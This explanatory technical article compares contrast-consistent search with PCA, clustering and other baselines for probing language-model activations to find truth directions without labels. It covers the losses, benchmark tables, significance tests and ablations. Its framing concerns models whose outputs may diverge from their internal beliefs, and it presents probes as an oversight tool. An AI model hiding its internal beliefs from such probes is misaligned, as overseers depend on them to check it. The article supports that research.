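# Contrast-consistent search compared with PCA, clustering and other simple baselines

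## What is contrast-consistent search, and what is it compared with?

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a method for training a small classifier, without labelled examples, to sort statements into true and false using a language model's internal activations. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They argued that because a statement and its negation cannot both be true, and few other properties that a language model encodes obey such a rule, a search for a property that obeys it should find truth. They also tested two much simpler statistical methods on the same inputs, and later researchers added more. These simpler methods contain no rule about negation, so if they perform as well as CCS, some other part of the procedure must explain its performance.

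A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In GPT-J, one of the models in the 2022 paper, an activation has 4,096 entries. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and leaves the model unchanged. The probes discussed here are linear, meaning they multiply each entry by a weight and add up the products. The list of weights, $\theta$, defines a direction in the space of activations, and the sum measures how far an activation lies along that direction.

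Probing is an alternative to prompting. *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (2023) explains that with prompting, a researcher can only redesign the question and compare the scores of the output tokens, whereas a probe works on the model's internal vectors. The distinction matters if a model's output can differ from what it represents internally. Burns and colleagues thought it could, because training on human text can lead a model to repeat common misconceptions, and training on human ratings can lead it to produce errors that the raters fail to notice.

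A probe that learns from human labels has a similar limit, because people can only label what they can check. Burns (2022) argued in *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* that unsupervised methods scale better for this reason, and hoped they might one day recover superhuman beliefs from a model's activations. The problem is still open, and in 2026 Anthropic was benchmarking probes and prompts for cases where human supervision is poor.

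CCS assumes that a probe trained with the correct labels would score well on the same activations. This requires the model to be able to evaluate the statement and to actually do so while processing it. Burns and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation and add that it is unclear when it is met.

### From a film review to two vectors

Burns and colleagues turn a review such as "I loved this movie" into a question about whether its sentiment is positive or negative, then answer the question both ways. This gives a contrast pair of texts, $x^+$ and $x^-$, which are identical except that $x^+$ ends in "positive" and $x^-$ ends in "negative". For this review $x^+$ is the true member, and for a hostile review it would be $x^-$. The method doesn't need labels because anyone can write both answers without knowing which is right.

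Any task with two mutually exclusive answers is suitable. For a general question, the answers are "Yes" and "No". When the task is to sort news articles by topic, the prompt lists two topics and the answers are "choice 1" and "choice 2".

The researcher then runs each text through the model separately and keeps the activation at the last token, by default from the last layer. By that token, the model has processed the review, the question and the proposed answer. This gives two vectors, $\phi(x^+)$ and $\phi(x^-)$. Some models, such as T5, have an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that produces the output. If the activations come from the encoder, its input must include the proposed answer, since otherwise the two vectors would be identical.

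The vectors differ for two reasons. One text ends in "positive" and the other in "negative", and one text is true and the other false. Only the difference in truth is of interest, and the difference in wording may well be larger. So Burns and colleagues collect the activations of all $n$ reviews and centre the two sets separately, with $\mu^+$ the mean over all the texts that end in "positive" and $\mu^-$ the mean over all those that end in "negative":

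$$\tilde{\phi}(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde{\phi}(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-$$

An example with invented numbers shows what this does. Suppose that, along one direction, the final word "positive" adds 5 and "negative" subtracts 5, while being true adds 1 and being false subtracts 1. The pair of texts for a favourable review then has values of 6 and −6, and the pair for a hostile review has 4 and −4, so the values differ mainly by final word. If half the reviews are favourable, the mean is 5 for texts ending in "positive" and −5 for texts ending in "negative". Subtracting each group's mean leaves the favourable pair at 1 and −1 and the hostile pair at −1 and 1, so every true text has a positive value and every false text has a negative one.

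Most of the rival methods use only the contrast difference,

$$c_i = \tilde{\phi}(x_i^+) - \tilde{\phi}(x_i^-),$$

which in the example is 2 for the favourable review and −2 for the hostile one. Both centred sets have mean zero, so the contrast differences have mean zero too. That makes zero a natural place to draw the line between the two groups, at least when the groups are of similar size.

In real activations, subtracting the mean removes only the average effect of the final word. If "negative" affects the activations differently after a long review than after a short one, that variation remains. Other differences between the two completions that are unrelated to truth can also remain. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS implicitly assumes that once normalization has removed the most prominent difference, the next most prominent one is knowledge,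 which may not be the case.

Researchers usually also rescale the activations. Burns and colleagues divide each set by a single number that depends on the average length of its vectors, and say the method works without this step. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues divide each entry by its standard deviation. Both groups normalize separately for each prompt template.

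### The probe and its two losses

The CCS probe turns a centred activation into a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the text is true:

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top \tilde{\phi}(x) + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $b$ is a bias term that shifts the probe's output up or down for all texts alike. Training has to choose $\theta$ and $b$ without knowing which texts are true. It does so by minimizing the sum of two penalties, averaged over all contrast pairs. The consistency loss is

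$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[\,p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\,\right]^2$$

and it is zero when the probabilities of the two members add up to one. On its own it has a useless solution. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every text satisfies the condition perfectly, because 0.5 and 0.5 add up to one, and tells nobody anything. Burns and colleagues therefore add the confidence loss:

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2$$

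This is small only if at least one member of the pair gets a probability near zero. It also has a useless solution on its own, since a probe that outputs 0 for every text brings it to zero. The sum rules out both. A few cases:

| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
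| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The confidence loss rewards values near 0 but not values near 1, which introduces a slight downward bias. Farquhar and colleagues correct this in their version.

Burns and colleagues interpret the two terms as two laws of logic, with the confidence loss representing the law of excluded middle (every statement is either true or false), although neither formula involves truth itself. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) describes CCS more broadly, as a test of whether a model represents a binary feature, such as the truth of a sentence. It also describes the two-term objective, published three years earlier, as "only partially understood".

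Burns and colleagues train the probe by starting from a random $\theta$ of length one and running a standard gradient-based optimizer for 1,000 passes over the data. They repeat this ten times from different random starts and keep the run with the lowest loss, which again needs no labels.

The trained probe gives two estimates of the probability that the review is positive, $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$. Training only pushes them towards each other, so they can differ, and the prediction uses their average:

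$$\tilde{p}(q_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,p(x_i^+) + (1 - p(x_i^-))\,\right]$$

If $p(x^+)$ is 0.9 and $p(x^-)$ is 0.3, the average is 0.8, which is above 0.5, and the answer is "positive".

The average exceeds 0.5 exactly when $p(x^+)$ is larger than $p(x^-)$. The sigmoid preserves order and the same $b$ appears on both sides, so $b$ cancels and the condition reduces to $\theta^\top c_i > 0$. A trained CCS probe therefore classifies each question by the sign of its contrast difference along one direction. The consistency loss, the confidence loss and the bias can affect the answers only through the direction learned in training.

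### Which group is the true one?

In the table above, the last two rows have the same loss and opposite answers. More generally, replacing $\theta$ and $b$ with $-\theta$ and $-b$ turns every probability $p$ into $1 - p$. The consistency loss stays the same, and so does the confidence loss whenever the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that gets every review right can therefore have the same loss as one that gets every review wrong, so CCS sorts the questions into two groups but does not determine which group is which.

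In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues settle this sign choice by scoring both ways of naming the groups on the test set and reporting the higher accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues do the same and call it truth-disambiguation. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, points out that this uses one bit of information from the test labels, so even a useless probe can score above 50%.

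Burns and colleagues also sketch a way to choose the sign without labels, at least in principle. If the probe has put two statements in different groups, one must be true and the other false. Joining them with "and" therefore gives a false statement, and joining them with "or" gives a true one. When the probe is run on these compounds, the group that receives the "and" statement is the false one. Two statements from the same group wouldn't work, because joining two true statements with "and" gives a true statement and joining two false ones gives a false statement, so the compound lands in the same group again.

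The remedy works only if the model can evaluate compound sentences and a probe trained on simple sentences still works on them. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang (2023), in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, similarly used conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised. But *CCS on compound sentences*, an online report on about 500 evaluations, found that probes trained on simple sentences were unlikely to work on conjunctions and disjunctions in Llama 2 70B. If a probe fails on "and" sentences, the remedy could label the groups the wrong way round.

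### The rival methods

The simplest rival that learns anything is the top-component method. It applies principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique for finding the directions along which data vary most, to the contrast differences, and keeps the first such direction:

$$\theta = \arg\max_{\|\theta\|=1} \operatorname{var}\{\theta^\top c_i\}$$

Questions with $\theta^\top c_i$ above zero form one group and the rest form the other. Burns and colleagues call the method CRC-TPC (contrastive representation clustering, top principal component), and many later writers call it PCA. The rationale is that the two texts in a contrast pair are almost identical except that one is true, so the main difference between their activations should relate to truth. Linear algebra is enough to compute $\theta$, without a training run. The method has the same ambiguity as CCS, because $\theta$ and $-\theta$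 give the same variance. The research group EleutherAI describes resolving this ambiguity with labels from the training set.

Variance has a drawback as a guide, which Burns and colleagues point out themselves. One could stretch a direction in the activations tenfold, shrink it again in the next layer, and leave the model's behaviour untouched, yet PCA would now favour that direction. Their second alternative, bimodal search (CRC-BSS in the papers), avoids the problem by looking at the shape of the data along a direction and ignoring the scale. It minimizes a ratio:

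$$L(\theta) = \frac{\operatorname{var}\{\theta^\top c_i \mid \theta^\top c_i < 0\} + \operatorname{var}\{\theta^\top c_i \mid \theta^\top c_i \ge 0\}}{\operatorname{var}\{\theta^\top c_i\}}$$

The numerator of the loss measures the spread within each side of zero, and the denominator measures the overall spread. If the contrast differences form two tight clusters, one on each side, the ratio is close to 0. If they form a single bell curve centred on zero, it is about 0.73. There is no formula for the best direction, so the search starts from 20 random directions, improves each by gradient descent and keeps the one with the lowest ratio. The loss resembles that of linear discriminant analysis, a classical method for separating groups, but that method needs to know the groups in advance.

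Farquhar and colleagues add k-means, a clustering algorithm, to the comparison, using two clusters. It places two centres at random among the contrast differences, assigns each point to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The boundary between the clusters is flat and lies halfway between the centres. It passes through zero when the clusters are the same size, but otherwise can lie to one side. K-means uses all the dimensions at once and does not look for a single best direction, although the line between the two centres serves as one.

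Roger sets a floor for the comparison by testing the CCS probe at its random starting point, without training it. This random probe uses the same contrast pairs, normalization and sign choice as CCS, so its accuracy cannot come from the consistency loss or any other training objective.

The ceiling is the supervised probe, a logistic regression that learns from the correct labels. Burns and colleagues feed it the two centred activations of each pair side by side, so its probability for "positive" is

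$$\sigma(w_+^\top \tilde{\phi}(x_i^+) + w_-^\top \tilde{\phi}(x_i^-) + b)$$

with a separate set of weights for each member. It has about twice as many parameters as a CCS probe and can draw on information that the contrast difference throws away. A gap between it and CCS thus reflects the labels and also, possibly, this extra freedom. It needs no sign choice, because the labels fix which side is which.

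The last rival ignores the activations and uses the model's own answer. In plain zero-shot prompting, the researcher asks the question and compares the scores $l_+$ and $l_-$ that the model gives to "positive" and "negative" as continuations. Models often lean towards one word whatever the review, so Burns and colleagues shift the threshold. Their calibrated zero-shot baseline answers "positive" when

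$$l_+ > l_- + \gamma$$

with $\gamma$ set so that half the answers come out positive. This takes no individual labels, but it does assume that the two classes are equally common, which Burns and colleagues had arranged by balancing their datasets. Models such as RoBERTa, which do not generate text in the ordinary way, needed a workaround. Burns and colleagues first fine-tuned them to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and took the difference between the probabilities of "entailment" and "contradiction" as the model's answer.

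*How well do truth probes generalise?*, an online comparison, sorts probing algorithms by whether they use true/false labels and whether they use grouped data, such as contrast pairs. The table below uses the same two criteria and adds the features that distinguish CCS. The labels column covers only training, not the choice of sign.

| Method | Labels | Contrast pairs | Consistency term | Bias term | Random initialization |
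|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it cancels in the prediction | Yes |
| Top-component method | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Bimodal search | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| K-means, two clusters | No | Yes | No | No, but the boundary can miss zero | Yes |
| Random probe | No | Yes | No | Untrained | Yes, and nothing else |
| Supervised probe | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Calibrated zero-shot | No | No | No | Threshold $\gamma$ | No |

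CCS is the only method with a consistency loss, but it also differs from the top-component method in having a confidence loss, a bias during training and a random start. If CCS scores a little higher, any of these differences could be the reason. A tie is easier to interpret, because both methods get the same contrast differences and classify them by the same rule, the sign along one direction.

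## How close do the simple methods come to CCS on the standard benchmarks?

Burns and colleagues made the first comparison in the paper that introduced CCS. Averaged over ten datasets and five language models, accuracy was 71.2% for CCS, 69.8% for bimodal search and 69.2% for the top-component method. Guessing would give 50%. Bimodal search and the top-component method have no consistency loss, yet both came within about two points of CCS.

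### The original experiment

The ten datasets cover a range of skills. Amazon and IMDB contain reviews to classify as positive or negative. AG News and DBpedia contain short texts to classify by topic. AG News has four topics and DBpedia has fourteen, so Burns and colleagues offered the correct topic and one wrong topic picked at random. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage. The task in QNLI is to judge whether a paragraph contains the answer to a question, and in RTE it is to judge whether one text implies another. COPA covers cause and effect, PIQA covers physical common sense, and Story Cloze involves choosing between two endings for a short story.

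They took 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from COPA), trained on 60% of them and tested on the other 40%, a total of 3,800 test questions. They worded each question in several ways, with an average of about nine prompt templates per dataset (5 for QNLI, 13 for IMDB). They trained each probe on all of a dataset's templates at once and averaged its score over those templates.

Of the six models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa have only an encoder, GPT-J has only a decoder, and T5, UnifiedQA and T0 have both. UnifiedQA and T0 are versions of T5 with further training, UnifiedQA on question answering and T0 on a wide range of tasks written as prompts. Burns and colleagues exclude T0, whose training data included nine of the ten datasets, from their averages.

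The table gives their accuracies in percent, with standard deviations in brackets. The last two columns subtract each rival's accuracy from that of CCS.

| Model | CCS | Top-component method | Bimodal search | CCS minus top-component | CCS minus bimodal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 62.1 (4.1) | 64.6 (5.8) | 62.6 (6.8) | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| DeBERTa | 78.5 (3.8) | 76.5 (5.7) | 76.8 (5.3) | 2.0 | 1.7 |
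| GPT-J | 61.7 (2.5) | 59.9 (3.7) | 60.7 (3.4) | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| T5 | 71.5 (3.0) | 66.7 (5.0) | 69.7 (3.3) | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| UnifiedQA | 82.1 (2.7) | 78.3 (3.3) | 79.3 (2.5) | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Mean of these five | 71.2 (3.2) | 69.2 (4.7) | 69.8 (4.3) | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| T0 | 77.6 (3.3) | 58.9 (13.0) | 76.7 (9.6) | 18.7 | 0.9 |

Most of CCS's lead over the top-component method comes from T5 and UnifiedQA. On the other three models, CCS averages 67.4% and the top-component method 67.0%, and on RoBERTa both simple methods beat CCS. UnifiedQA is a retrained T5, so whatever favours CCS in one may also favour it in the other. The two leads are therefore weaker evidence than leads on two unrelated models would be. Bimodal search stays closer to CCS, never more than 2.8 points behind.

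T0 is the only model on which a simple method fails badly. The top-component method reaches only 58.9%, while bimodal search on the same activations is within a point of CCS. A plausible explanation is that something other than truth varies most among T0's contrast differences, and the top component captures that instead. The averages exclude T0, perhaps for good reason, but including it would increase CCS's lead over the top-component method from 2.0 points to 4.8 and leave its lead over bimodal search at about 1.3.

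The bracketed figures measure how much accuracy varies from one prompt template to another, and are not error bars. Burns and colleagues say that CCS halves a model's sensitivity to prompts, which matches the table, where CCS has a deviation of 3.2 and calibrated zero-shot prompting has 6.1. The figures exclude variation between random seeds, because CCS keeps the run with the lowest loss out of ten.

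CCS beats its rivals more consistently on prompt sensitivity than on accuracy. Its deviation is smaller than the top-component method's on all six models, and smaller than bimodal search's on every model except UnifiedQA. This might matter more than two points of average accuracy to someone who must use a single prompt and has no labels to help choose it.

Burns and colleagues repeated the comparison with a prefix before each prompt, meant to mislead the model, that listed questions with absurd answers (for instance, that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon). CCS again averaged 71.2% and the top-component method 69.2%, while bimodal search fell to 68.6%. The gaps on individual models changed much more. On DeBERTa, CCS went from 2.0 points ahead of the top-component method to 1.6 points behind it. Its lead over bimodal search grew from 1.8 points to 8.0 on T5 and shrank from 2.8 to 0.7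 on UnifiedQA. A lead of a point or two on one model therefore means little. The lead over the top-component method on T5 and UnifiedQA is more reliable, since it appeared again, at 5.1 and 7.8 points.

### Is a two-point gap more than noise?

Burns and colleagues estimate how far an accuracy in their table could be off because of which questions happened to be in the sample. If a method has accuracy $p$ on $n$ questions, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. This is largest when $p$ is 0.5, which gives an upper bound:

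$$\text{se} \le \frac{1}{2\sqrt{3800}} \approx 0.8\%$$

The bound ignores the averaging over prompts and models, so the true error is probably somewhat smaller. They then apply a Wald test, a standard way of checking whether an estimate $\hat{\mu}$ differs from a reference value $\mu_0$, and print the statistic as

$$W = \frac{\mu_0 - \hat{\mu}}{\text{se}(\hat{\mu})^2}$$

The Wald statistic in Burns and colleagues' paper appears to lack a square in the numerator. A Wald statistic divides the squared difference by the squared standard error, and only that version follows the $\chi^2$ distribution they compare it with. In their main example, CCS scores 71.2% and calibrated zero-shot prompting scores 67.2%. The printed formula gives −625 for this example, but a $\chi^2$ variable cannot be negative. Squaring the difference gives 25, which is still significant at the 0.00001 level they report.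 So the missing square is probably a slip in the write-up and does not change their conclusion.

The second simplification, which matters more, is that the test treats the reference accuracy as exact, although it is estimated from the same 3,800 questions and has its own error. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or about 1.1 points. Burns and colleagues do not mention the two simple methods in their list of significant results, but the same calculation works for those methods. Each p-value below is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two methods being compared were equally accurate.

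| CCS compared with | Gap in points | p-value, rival's accuracy exact | p-value, both uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated zero-shot | 4.0 | 0.0000006 | 0.0004 |
| Top-component method | 2.0 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Bimodal search | 1.4 | 0.08 | 0.22 |

CCS's lead over zero-shot prompting is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level in both columns, though the evidence is less strong in the last one. Its lead over the top-component method is significant in only one column, and its lead over bimodal search is significant in neither.

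The last column is too pessimistic, however, because it treats the methods as if they had answered different questions. In fact they answered the same ones. If a question is so hard that both get it wrong, it lowers both scores and has no effect on the gap. A paired test takes advantage of this by looking only at the questions on which exactly one method is right. If $d$ is the share of such questions and $\delta$ is the gap, the standard error of the gap is

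$$\sqrt{\frac{d - \delta^2}{n}}$$

If CCS and the top-component method give different answers to 10% of the questions, the standard error of the gap in their accuracy is 0.5 points. A gap of 2.0 points is then nearly four standard errors, far too large to attribute to chance. If their errors were independent, the two methods would differ on about 42% of the questions, and the same gap would be less than two standard errors.

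We can't tell from the published accuracies which case is closer to the truth. But Farquhar and colleagues found, on their own models, that CCS and PCA agreed more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would, so a paired test on the original data would probably give a smaller p-value than the one in the last column.

Even a very small p-value would only show that CCS would keep its lead on new questions from the same ten datasets, put to the same models. There are only five data points for judging whether it would keep that lead on another model. CCS's lead over the top-component method ranges from −2.5 to 4.8 across the five models, with a mean of 2.0 and a standard error of about 1.25. The mean is about 1.6 standard errors above zero, which is weak evidence, and weaker still because two of the models are related. CCS may well be slightly better on this benchmark, but the results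 give little reason to expect the same advantage elsewhere.

### Salient truth or useful pairs?

Burns and colleagues took the good results of the simple methods as evidence that truth is a salient feature of a model's activations, meaning one that is easy to find. In their view, the top-component method works because truth often lies along a direction in which the contrast differences vary a lot, and bimodal search works because true and false answers often form separate clusters. That salience would also help explain how CCS can succeed without labels.

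They also found that CCS often needs only a few unlabelled contrast pairs. They trained it on 1, 2, 4 or more pairs, using one prompt template per dataset, and repeated each test with 32 different samples. More pairs helped, but CCS sometimes did well after training on a single pair.

The single-pair result casts doubt on the idea that consistency singles out truth. A probe along almost any direction in which the two activations of one pair differ can give one text a probability near 1 and the other a probability near 0, if its weights are scaled up and its bias is adjusted. This brings both losses close to zero, so with one pair the losses rule out almost no directions. If the probe still classifies other questions well, the information must come mainly from the pair itself and from how training moves the weights.

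In May 2023 the machine-learning researcher Scott Emmons argued more generally that the contrast pairs are responsible for almost all of CCS's performance. Emmons divided CCS into two steps, building contrast pairs and then searching for a direction that satisfies the consistency conditions. When Burns and colleagues kept the pairs and replaced the search, accuracy fell only from 71.2% to 69.2% with PCA and 69.8% with bimodal search, which is 97% and 98% of CCS's accuracy. Emmons concluded that good performance does not require the consistency loss, though other researchers had repeatedly explained CCS to Emmons by the second step and hardly mentioned the first. Emmons thought that Burns and colleagues were making much the same point when they called truth salient.

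These percentages slightly overstate how close the simple methods come to CCS, because a coin flip would already reach 70% of CCS's accuracy. The top-component method achieves 91% of CCS's gain over the 50% chance level, and bimodal search achieves 93%. These results still support the claim that the choice of search method matters little on these datasets.

The claim about the pairs themselves has less direct support. All three methods in the table, including CCS, use contrast pairs, so the comparison cannot measure how much accuracy would drop without them. CCS can't run without pairs because its loss is defined on them, so a fuller test would have to include a method such as PCA on the activations of single, unpaired texts. Emmons cites a precedent from outside this benchmark, in which Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) took ten pairs of gendered words, such as "she" and "he", and subtracted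 one word's vector from the other's. They found that the first principal component of these differences accounted for most of the variation, and that direction sorted other words by gender. Emmons worried that these examples might be cherry-picked and used them mainly for intuition.

Emmons, crediting Nora Belrose, showed that the variance PCA maximizes can be split into terms resembling both CCS losses, which complicates the claim that the simple methods ignore consistency altogether.

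Emmons guessed that the last two points might come from the bias term, which CCS has and the other two methods lack, and suggested two ways to check this but ran neither. One was to report the area under the ROC curve, which measures how reliably a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones and does not depend on where the threshold lies. The other was to let a clustering algorithm choose the threshold for PCA.

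The bias cannot give CCS a better threshold than the other two methods, because it cancels in the prediction and leaves all three with a threshold of zero. In its 2026 benchmark, Anthropic computes a probe's truth score by projecting the difference between the two activations onto the probe's direction, with no bias term. The bias could still somewhat change the direction CCS learns during training, but a better threshold for PCA would not reproduce that effect.

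Emmons recommended that anyone building on the CCS work start with PCA on the contrast differences, because it is the simplest approach. EleutherAI used this top-component method as the starting point for VINC-S, its successor to CCS. It also described the effectiveness of CCS as highly variable across runs, datasets and models.

### The Google DeepMind replication

Farquhar and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested CCS, PCA and k-means on a much larger model, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They also tested the 11-billion-parameter T5, which the original experiment also used, and an instruction-tuned version of T5. They mainly wanted to see how distracting text in a prompt affects the results, but they also ran ordinary prompts for comparison, and those runs amount to a replication of the original result.

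They used only three of the ten datasets: IMDB, BoolQ and DBpedia. They dropped the others for legal reasons or because Burns and colleagues had reported poor accuracy on them. They used one prompt template per dataset, after checking that using several made no major difference.

On IMDB with Chinchilla, all three unsupervised methods scored highly with the ordinary prompt, in line with the original findings. BoolQ was harder, and accuracy was not high. Farquhar and colleagues read activations from layer 30 of Chinchilla's 80 layers in most of their experiments. That layer may have happened to suit the simple methods, so they repeated the comparison at other layers. Overall, PCA and k-means did as well as CCS or better. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that the success of unsupervised learning on contrast pairs has little to do with the consistency structure behind CCS, and said their experiments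 largely agreed with Emmons.

Farquhar and colleagues trained 50 probes with different seeds and reported them all, not just the one with the lowest loss, to see how robust the methods were. This doesn't hurt PCA, which gives almost the same answer every time, but it includes failed CCS runs that the original procedure would have discarded. Those runs may account for some of the disadvantage of CCS in these results, so the results do not establish that PCA would beat a CCS probe chosen by its loss.

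The k-means results are also relevant to Emmons's question about thresholds, since k-means, unlike PCA here, is not restricted to a threshold of zero. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods performed similarly in all their experiments. The fixed threshold therefore seems to reduce PCA's performance very little, at least on datasets like theirs, which had equal numbers of each answer.

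The most informative result may be the one on DBpedia with T5, where the unsupervised methods CCS, PCA and k-means all scored close to chance, although a supervised probe could solve the task from the same activations. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the information was present but not salient enough for the unsupervised methods to find. CCS should have an advantage over PCA in such a case, because its consistency loss is supposed to favor truth over more prominent features and PCA has no way to do so, but it did no better. The evidence that the information was present is not conclusive, because Farquhar and colleagues report the supervised probe's accuracy on its own training examples, and a probe with many weights can partly memorize those.

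## Why do such different methods find nearly the same direction?

CCS and PCA both failed on DBpedia with T5, and both succeeded on most other datasets. Some researchers now treat them as interchangeable. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), for example, mentions "CCS or PCA" as ways to find directions that separate contradictory statements. Their results are similar even though only CCS has an explicit rule about negation. Algebra explains part of this similarity, and experiments explain the rest. The experiments also show that the two directions are much less alike than their accuracies would lead one to expect.

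### Splitting the variance

A direction $\theta$ gives every text a score. Let $X = \theta^\top \tilde{\phi}(x^+)$ be the score of the first member of a contrast pair and $Y = \theta^\top \tilde{\phi}(x^-)$ the score of the second. The top-component method chooses the $\theta$ of length one for which $X - Y$ varies most across the questions. The variance of a difference always splits into three parts:

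$$\operatorname{Var}(X-Y) = \operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Y) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y)$$

A variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, and a covariance is the mean of the products minus the product of the means. Writing these out gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(X-Y) = E[X^2] - E[X]^2 + E[Y^2] - E[Y]^2 - 2\left(E[XY] - E[X]E[Y]\right)$$

Centring the activations has already made $E[X]$ and $E[Y]$ zero, so most of this disappears:

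$$\operatorname{Var}(X-Y) = E[X^2] + E[Y^2] - 2E[XY]$$

This decomposition comes from Nora Belrose. The first two terms grow as the scores move away from zero, much as the confidence loss rewards probabilities far from 0.5. The last term is positive when $X$ and $Y$ tend to have opposite signs, which the consistency loss also rewards for a statement and its negation.

EleutherAI uses the decomposition to answer the complaint that the top component has no obvious reason to track truth. Its heading, "PCA on contrast pairs implies negation-consistency", is too strong, because PCA maximizes the sum of the terms, so large scores can make up for poor consistency. Suppose that every pair scores either 1 and −1 or −1 and 1 along direction A, while the pairs along direction B score 8 and 4, 4 and 8, −4 and −8, or −8 and −4, all equally often. The sum is larger for B, even though both scores in each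 pair have the same sign.

| Direction | $E[X^2] + E[Y^2]$ | $-2E[XY]$ | $\operatorname{Var}(X-Y)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 80 | −64 | 16 |

Direction A is perfectly consistent, but PCA returns direction B. Along B, both members of every pair lie on the same side of zero, so a probe would classify both as true or both as false.

A change of variables shows how loose PCA's version of consistency is. Let $m$ be the midpoint of the two scores and $g$ half the gap between them, so that $X = m + g$ and $Y = m - g$. The two parts of the decomposition become

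$$E[X^2] + E[Y^2] = 2E[g^2] + 2E[m^2], \qquad -2E[XY] = 2E[g^2] - 2E[m^2]$$

When we add the consistency and confidence terms, the midpoint cancels and only $4E[g^2]$ is left. Large midpoints lower the first term and raise the second by the same amount. PCA therefore rewards opposite scores only because they are far apart, and it does not penalize a pair whose scores are both high or both low.

CCS has a consistency term, which penalizes the probe when its two probabilities don't add up to one. If the bias is zero, they add up to one exactly when $X + Y = 0$, which means the midpoint is zero. But a CCS probe's answers depend only on the sign of $X - Y$, not on the midpoint, so penalizing a nonzero midpoint can help only by leading training to a better direction. How much it helps has to be measured experimentally.

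### Removing one loss at a time

Schouten and Bloem trained CCS probes with both losses, with only the confidence loss and with only the consistency loss. They used activations from layer 16 of Meta's Llama-2-7b and repeated each run with 30 seeds. The datasets were Amazon, IMDB and three sets of short factual statements, one each on comparisons, Spanish–English translations and which countries cities are in. The table gives mean accuracies in percent, with standard deviations across seeds in brackets.

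| Dataset | Both losses | Confidence loss only | Consistency loss only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 (0) | 100 (1) | 66 (11) |
| Translations | 99 (0) | 96 (8) | 64 (13) |
| Cities | 99 (0) | 98 (4) | 70 (14) |
| Amazon | 93 (0) | 94 (0) | 67 (9) |
| IMDB | 87 (0) | 81 (9) | 60 (6) |
| Mean | 95.6 | 93.8 | 65.4 |

Removing the consistency loss, which gave CCS its name and rationale, lowers performance by 1.8 points on average, while removing the confidence loss lowers it by 30. The consistency loss still seems to have some use, because without it the results on translations, cities and IMDB vary more from seed to seed.

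The confidence loss can train Schouten and Bloem's probes on its own because the activations are centred and the probes have no bias term. The scores of each group therefore average zero, so they cannot all be low enough for the probe to output 0 for every text. That solution would satisfy the confidence loss, and Burns and colleagues relied on the consistency loss to rule it out.

The confidence loss must do more than prevent the useless solution of 0.5 for every text, because the consistency loss alone does poorly even when that solution is blocked. A probe without a bias can reach the useless solution in two ways. Its weights can shrink to zero, or $\theta$ can point in a direction along which the training activations do not vary. Such directions exist whenever there are fewer training texts than dimensions. Schouten and Bloem blocked the first route by fixing the length of $\theta$ at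 one, and the second by removing those directions from the data beforehand. The consistency loss alone still reached only 58% to 74%, while full CCS with the same two changes did as well as before.

Schouten and Bloem think it pulls the probe towards directions of high variance. If the length of $\theta$ is fixed, the scores can be extreme only when $\theta$ points in a direction along which the activations spread widely. To test this, they took the first $K$ principal components of the activations and measured how much of the learned direction lay in the space they span:

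$$\lambda^K(\theta) = \frac{\|V_K\,\theta\|}{\|\theta\|}$$

Here the rows of $V_K$ are the components. The measure is 1 if $\theta$ lies entirely within the space they span and 0 if $\theta$ is perpendicular to that space. On IMDB, probes trained with only the consistency loss were almost perpendicular to the space of the top components. Adding the confidence loss increased the measure. Probes trained with only the confidence loss had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the first component. Ignoring sign, cosine similarity ranges from 0 for perpendicular directions to 1 for identical ones. Llama-2-7b's activations have 4,096 entries, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.01.

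The same measurements may explain why the consistency loss does badly alone. An easy way to make $X + Y$ small is to pick a direction along which $X$ and $Y$ are both small. All the probabilities are then close to 0.5, so each pair adds up to about one regardless of the statements' content. Schouten and Bloem conclude that consistency should be judged relative to the variance along a direction, and base their own method on that idea.

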